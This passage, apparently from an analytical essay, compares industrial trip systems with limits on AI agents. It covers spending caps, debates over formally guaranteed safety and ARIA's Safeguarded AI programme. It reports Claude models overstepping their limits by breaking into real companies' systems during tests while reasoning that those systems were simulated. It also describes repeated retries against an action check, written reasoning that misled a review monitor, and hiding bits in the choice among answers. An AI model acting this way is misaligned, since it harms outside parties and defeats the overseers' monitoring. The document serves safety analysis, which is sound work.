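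A limited claim of this kind still holds when the model changes, because the daily cap does not depend on the model. This is a large practical advantage because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many companies build on models that an outside supplier can change without notice, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. An update may still change how often the agent hits the cap. If refusals rise from two a month to two a day after an update, the agent is probably making different decisions within the limits too, and the company should look at the orders that the gateway allowed.

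## Which conditions of plant safety hold for AI agents

Plant safety depends on seven conditions: the danger shows in a variable that instruments can measure, engineers know roughly where harm begins, stopping is safe, the limit acts in time, the process does not work against the limit, the plant changes slowly enough for old tests to stay valid, and failures are frequent and independent enough to count. For AI agents, a daily spending cap works much like a trip setting, but it is less clear what a limit would measure when companies use agents to write campaign messages or carry out research.

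### Measuring the danger

A runaway in the example tank raises the temperature whatever its cause, so one thermometer can detect even a runaway whose cause nobody foresaw. An agent's payments are just as easy to measure, because the tool call contains the amount and the recipient.

A persuasive message does its harm through what people believe or do after reading it. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that someone may post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so its developer cannot know whose beliefs to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead when presented out of context. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) separates rules about a system's outputs from rules about the outcomes. Checking an outcome requires a model of the world that connects outputs to outcomes.

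A company could measure a proxy instead, such as a score for manipulative wording. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal use can stop doing so once a system optimises against the proxy. The level transmitter at Texas City was also a bad proxy, but nothing in the plant was optimising to keep its reading low. An agent rewarded for persuading people might well find wording that passes the check and still misleads.

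A better approach is to measure a later outcome that is easier to define. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car to recognise every object correctly. Similarly, a spending cap can limit an AI agent's purchases without a definition of which purchases are sensible.

### Knowing where harm begins

Chemists can heat a sample to find the temperature at which it decomposes, such as 140 °C. For an AI agent's payments, the owner sets the limit by deciding how much money the company can afford to lose. Many other harms have no number that could serve as a limit. Lee and colleagues note that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on known failure modes, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it.

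Dickson's example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body, with its about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

A machine that refuses known pathogens on a fixed list is much easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues include it among their near-term examples, along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Both sides could probably agree on that machine, but it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

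Plants do not always meet this condition either. The company in Jacksonville did not know about the second reaction that destroyed its reactor. But a laboratory test could have revealed it, and no comparable test exists for the harm a piece of advice may do.

### The dispute over quantified guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want the most dangerous AI systems to come with something like a reactor's safety analysis, in three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the chance that it fails. For the example tank, the three parts would be the heat model, the 130 °C safety limit, and the calculation that the temperature peaks at 124 °C.

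They argue that testing alone cannot give this assurance. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test.

Critics doubt that the proof would cover what matters. Dickson points out that engineers proved the software on the Perseverance Mars lander free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time identifying specific threats.

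Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the exact value. Plant engineers use pessimistic assumptions in the same way.

This works well for temperatures, but one reader asked Ammann how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as having a range of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. But a range wide enough to be realistic would include people who react badly to almost anything, so hardly any message would count as safe.

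Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This argument has two weaknesses. The AI's knowledge may be in a form that people cannot inspect, and guaranteeing safety against every plan is harder than finding the one working plan an attacker needs.

They do give a simple formula for what an imperfect model is worth. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

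(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that probability is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests guaranteeing safety over short periods. In one design, a capable controller runs only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety, and the proof has to cover only the next two steps. The gap between a plant's trip setting and its safety limit is likewise meant to leave enough room to return the plant to safety.

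Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to run AI in safety-critical settings behind verified "gatekeepers", and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only that way.

ARIA has since changed course twice. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped its machine-learning strand because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the abilities it meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May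 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Neither the revised plan nor the programme's page reports a deployed AI system with a quantified guarantee, the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

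ARIA's move to cybersecurity fits the critics' view that proofs suit closed, well-understood domains. It is only weak evidence, because ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and politics. Proofs have a good record in software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

### Stopping safely and in time

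Stopping an agent is usually easier than stopping a plant, because suspended software doesn't produce decay heat, which melted the cores at Fukushima. A half-finished order for office supplies, for example, can wait until morning. Stopping an agent that balances an electricity grid is harder, because a backup controller must be ready to take over. Stopping may also become harder over time. If a company's staff forget how to do the agent's work, stopping the agent could be as costly as stopping the slurry was for Kaiser, and managers would have the same motive to bypass the limit.

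An agent can be safer than a plant when it comes to timing. A plant's trip has to act before the process becomes dangerous, and the trip in the example tank had 67 seconds to spare. An action gateway has no such deadline, because it holds the payment until the check is complete.

The advantage disappears when nobody can recognise the harm at the moment of the action. A flawed research result may cause harm a year later, after other people have built on it. A gateway could hold back the report, but nothing would trigger it to do so. The best remedy is to act in stages, for example by sending a message to 100 people and waiting a day before sending it to 100,000. This helps only with harm that shows up quickly in a small group.

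### When something works against the limit

The calculation of a trip's PFD assumes that faults arise by chance, but attackers can also cause them deliberately. In 2017, attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached its safety controllers, and installed malware now known as Triton.

According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault that made the safety system shut the plant down twice. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes this to bugs in the malware. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The United States has charged an employee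 of a Russian state research institute, but the charges remain allegations.

The Triton attack shows that a safety system can be a target, and that redundancy gives little protection if one intruder can reach every copy. Common-cause factors estimated from past faults don't account for such an intruder. The controllers did fail safe, but only because the attackers had made mistakes. The case is little evidence of whether an AI would attack a safety system, since people chose the target and the plant process was passive. The FBI advises keeping safety systems on isolated networks and allowing data to flow only out of them.

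More direct evidence about AI comes from four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The instructions did not state which systems were off limits. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

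| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Its written reasoning kept describing a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the target's | It recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
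| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | It ran checks, concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped once it recognised the error |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet analysed in depth; it had tried and failed to abort the task |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) first described three of these cases, which the company then regarded as closer to operational failures. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September and now considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

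The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model admitted more possible harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. These are the company's findings about its own products, and it has given the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently.

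The incidents show that telling a model where a boundary lies does not enforce it. The barrier was missing in all four, so they do not show a model defeating a working limit, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. Other cases come closer to showing a model defeating such a limit. Anthropic's July account mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions there.

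An agent does not need to be hostile to wear down a limit, because it can simply keep trying. Anthropic estimates that the automatic check in Claude Code would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. In a few reruns the model often responded to a refusal with a similar action, which the check then refused as well. Suppose that a check wrongly passes 1% of forbidden requests, independently each time. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

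1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the gateway suspends the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to about 3%. An exact rule, such as a spending cap, doesn't have this gap as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

The check also must not depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor would probably have caught nothing if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. It would be sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either run raises an alarm.

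### Tests that go out of date

A plant can rely on last year's valve test because it still has the same valve, but AI developers replace their models every few months. In September, Anthropic tested eight models in two simulated situations. In one, the model could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside its stated scope. In the other, it could finish an ordinary technical task only by getting past the boundary of its test environment.

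| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A company that had approved Opus 4.7 based on the first test would have learned little about Mythos 5. Results on the second test don't predict results on the first very well either, as Mythos 5.1 shows. The percentages are also uncertain, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that something in their surroundings was fake. Unlike a valve, a model may therefore behave differently because it is being tested.

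An AI agent's surroundings change as well. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a good safety record, which could become less safe if other drivers learn they can cut in front of it.

One advantage of AI is that a developer can run the same simulated emergency 150 times on each new model, which no plant could do with a full tank. Fixed rules such as the daily cap do not depend on the model, so only the rest of the safety argument needs retesting for each new model.

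### Counting failures

Norwegian platforms test enough valves to measure how often they fail, but Anthropic's incidents show how difficult the same calculation is for AI agents. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found four incidents, or one in 120 million. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three, or one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, and neither predicts how often a different agent would do harm in a different setting.

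The failures were not independent either. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and all four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident attacked the same company. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake on the same input, so a second copy adds less protection than a second valve does in a plant.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using different models to check for malicious inputs. If the models fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, as they do for separate layers at a plant. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor built on another Claude model, Opus 4.8, so developers should test for independence before relying on it.

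A long record of trouble-free operation is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the 95% confidence test used earlier for trips, that record supports only the claim that the car fails at most about three times per million miles.

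They also argue that theory can partly replace counting. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That is encouraging, but bridge engineers learned from many collapses, and the worst AI failures would do too much harm for a society to learn about them in the same way.

Companies can at least count refusals, which are far more common than accidents, but they cannot tell from that count how often the agent causes harm that no rule covers.

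### Narrow and open-ended actions

The answers depend much more on the type of action than on the model:

| Condition | Payment | Instrument command | Persuasive message | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Known boundary | The owner sets it | Usually, from equipment ratings | No | Seldom for new findings |
| Safe to stop | Usually | Usually, sometimes with a backup | Only before sending | Usually |
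| Limit acts in time | Yes | Yes, if the check is fast | Harm may appear later | Harm may appear much later |
| Nothing works against the limit | Only if there is no other route | Only if there is no other route | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Tests stay valid | Yes, for the cap | Yes, for fixed limits | No | No |
| Failures can be counted | Refusals can | Equipment faults can | Hardly | Hardly |

Payments and instrument commands can therefore meet most of the conditions. A safety filter can help where a command's safe range changes with the state of the equipment. The fifth condition is the weak point because it depends on closing off other routes to the same action.

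A company can also put narrow limits around an open-ended task. Finding a way into a computer is a very open-ended task, but the tests that went wrong needed only a simple, measurable limit that allowed no traffic to the public internet. Someone could have checked this limit before each run. A research agent can have similar limits on network access, computing time and laboratory equipment, but these would not show whether its findings were true or safe to publish.

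Ammann describes a stricter version for some technical problems. If a proof shows that an AI's answer is the only correct one, the AI can influence the world only by giving that answer or declining to give it. If 1,024 answers would be equally acceptable, the AI could hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ammann suggests capping the number of bits that could be hidden this way when uniqueness is too hard to prove. The method works only for questions whose answers a computer can check, which excludes most research and nearly all persuasion.
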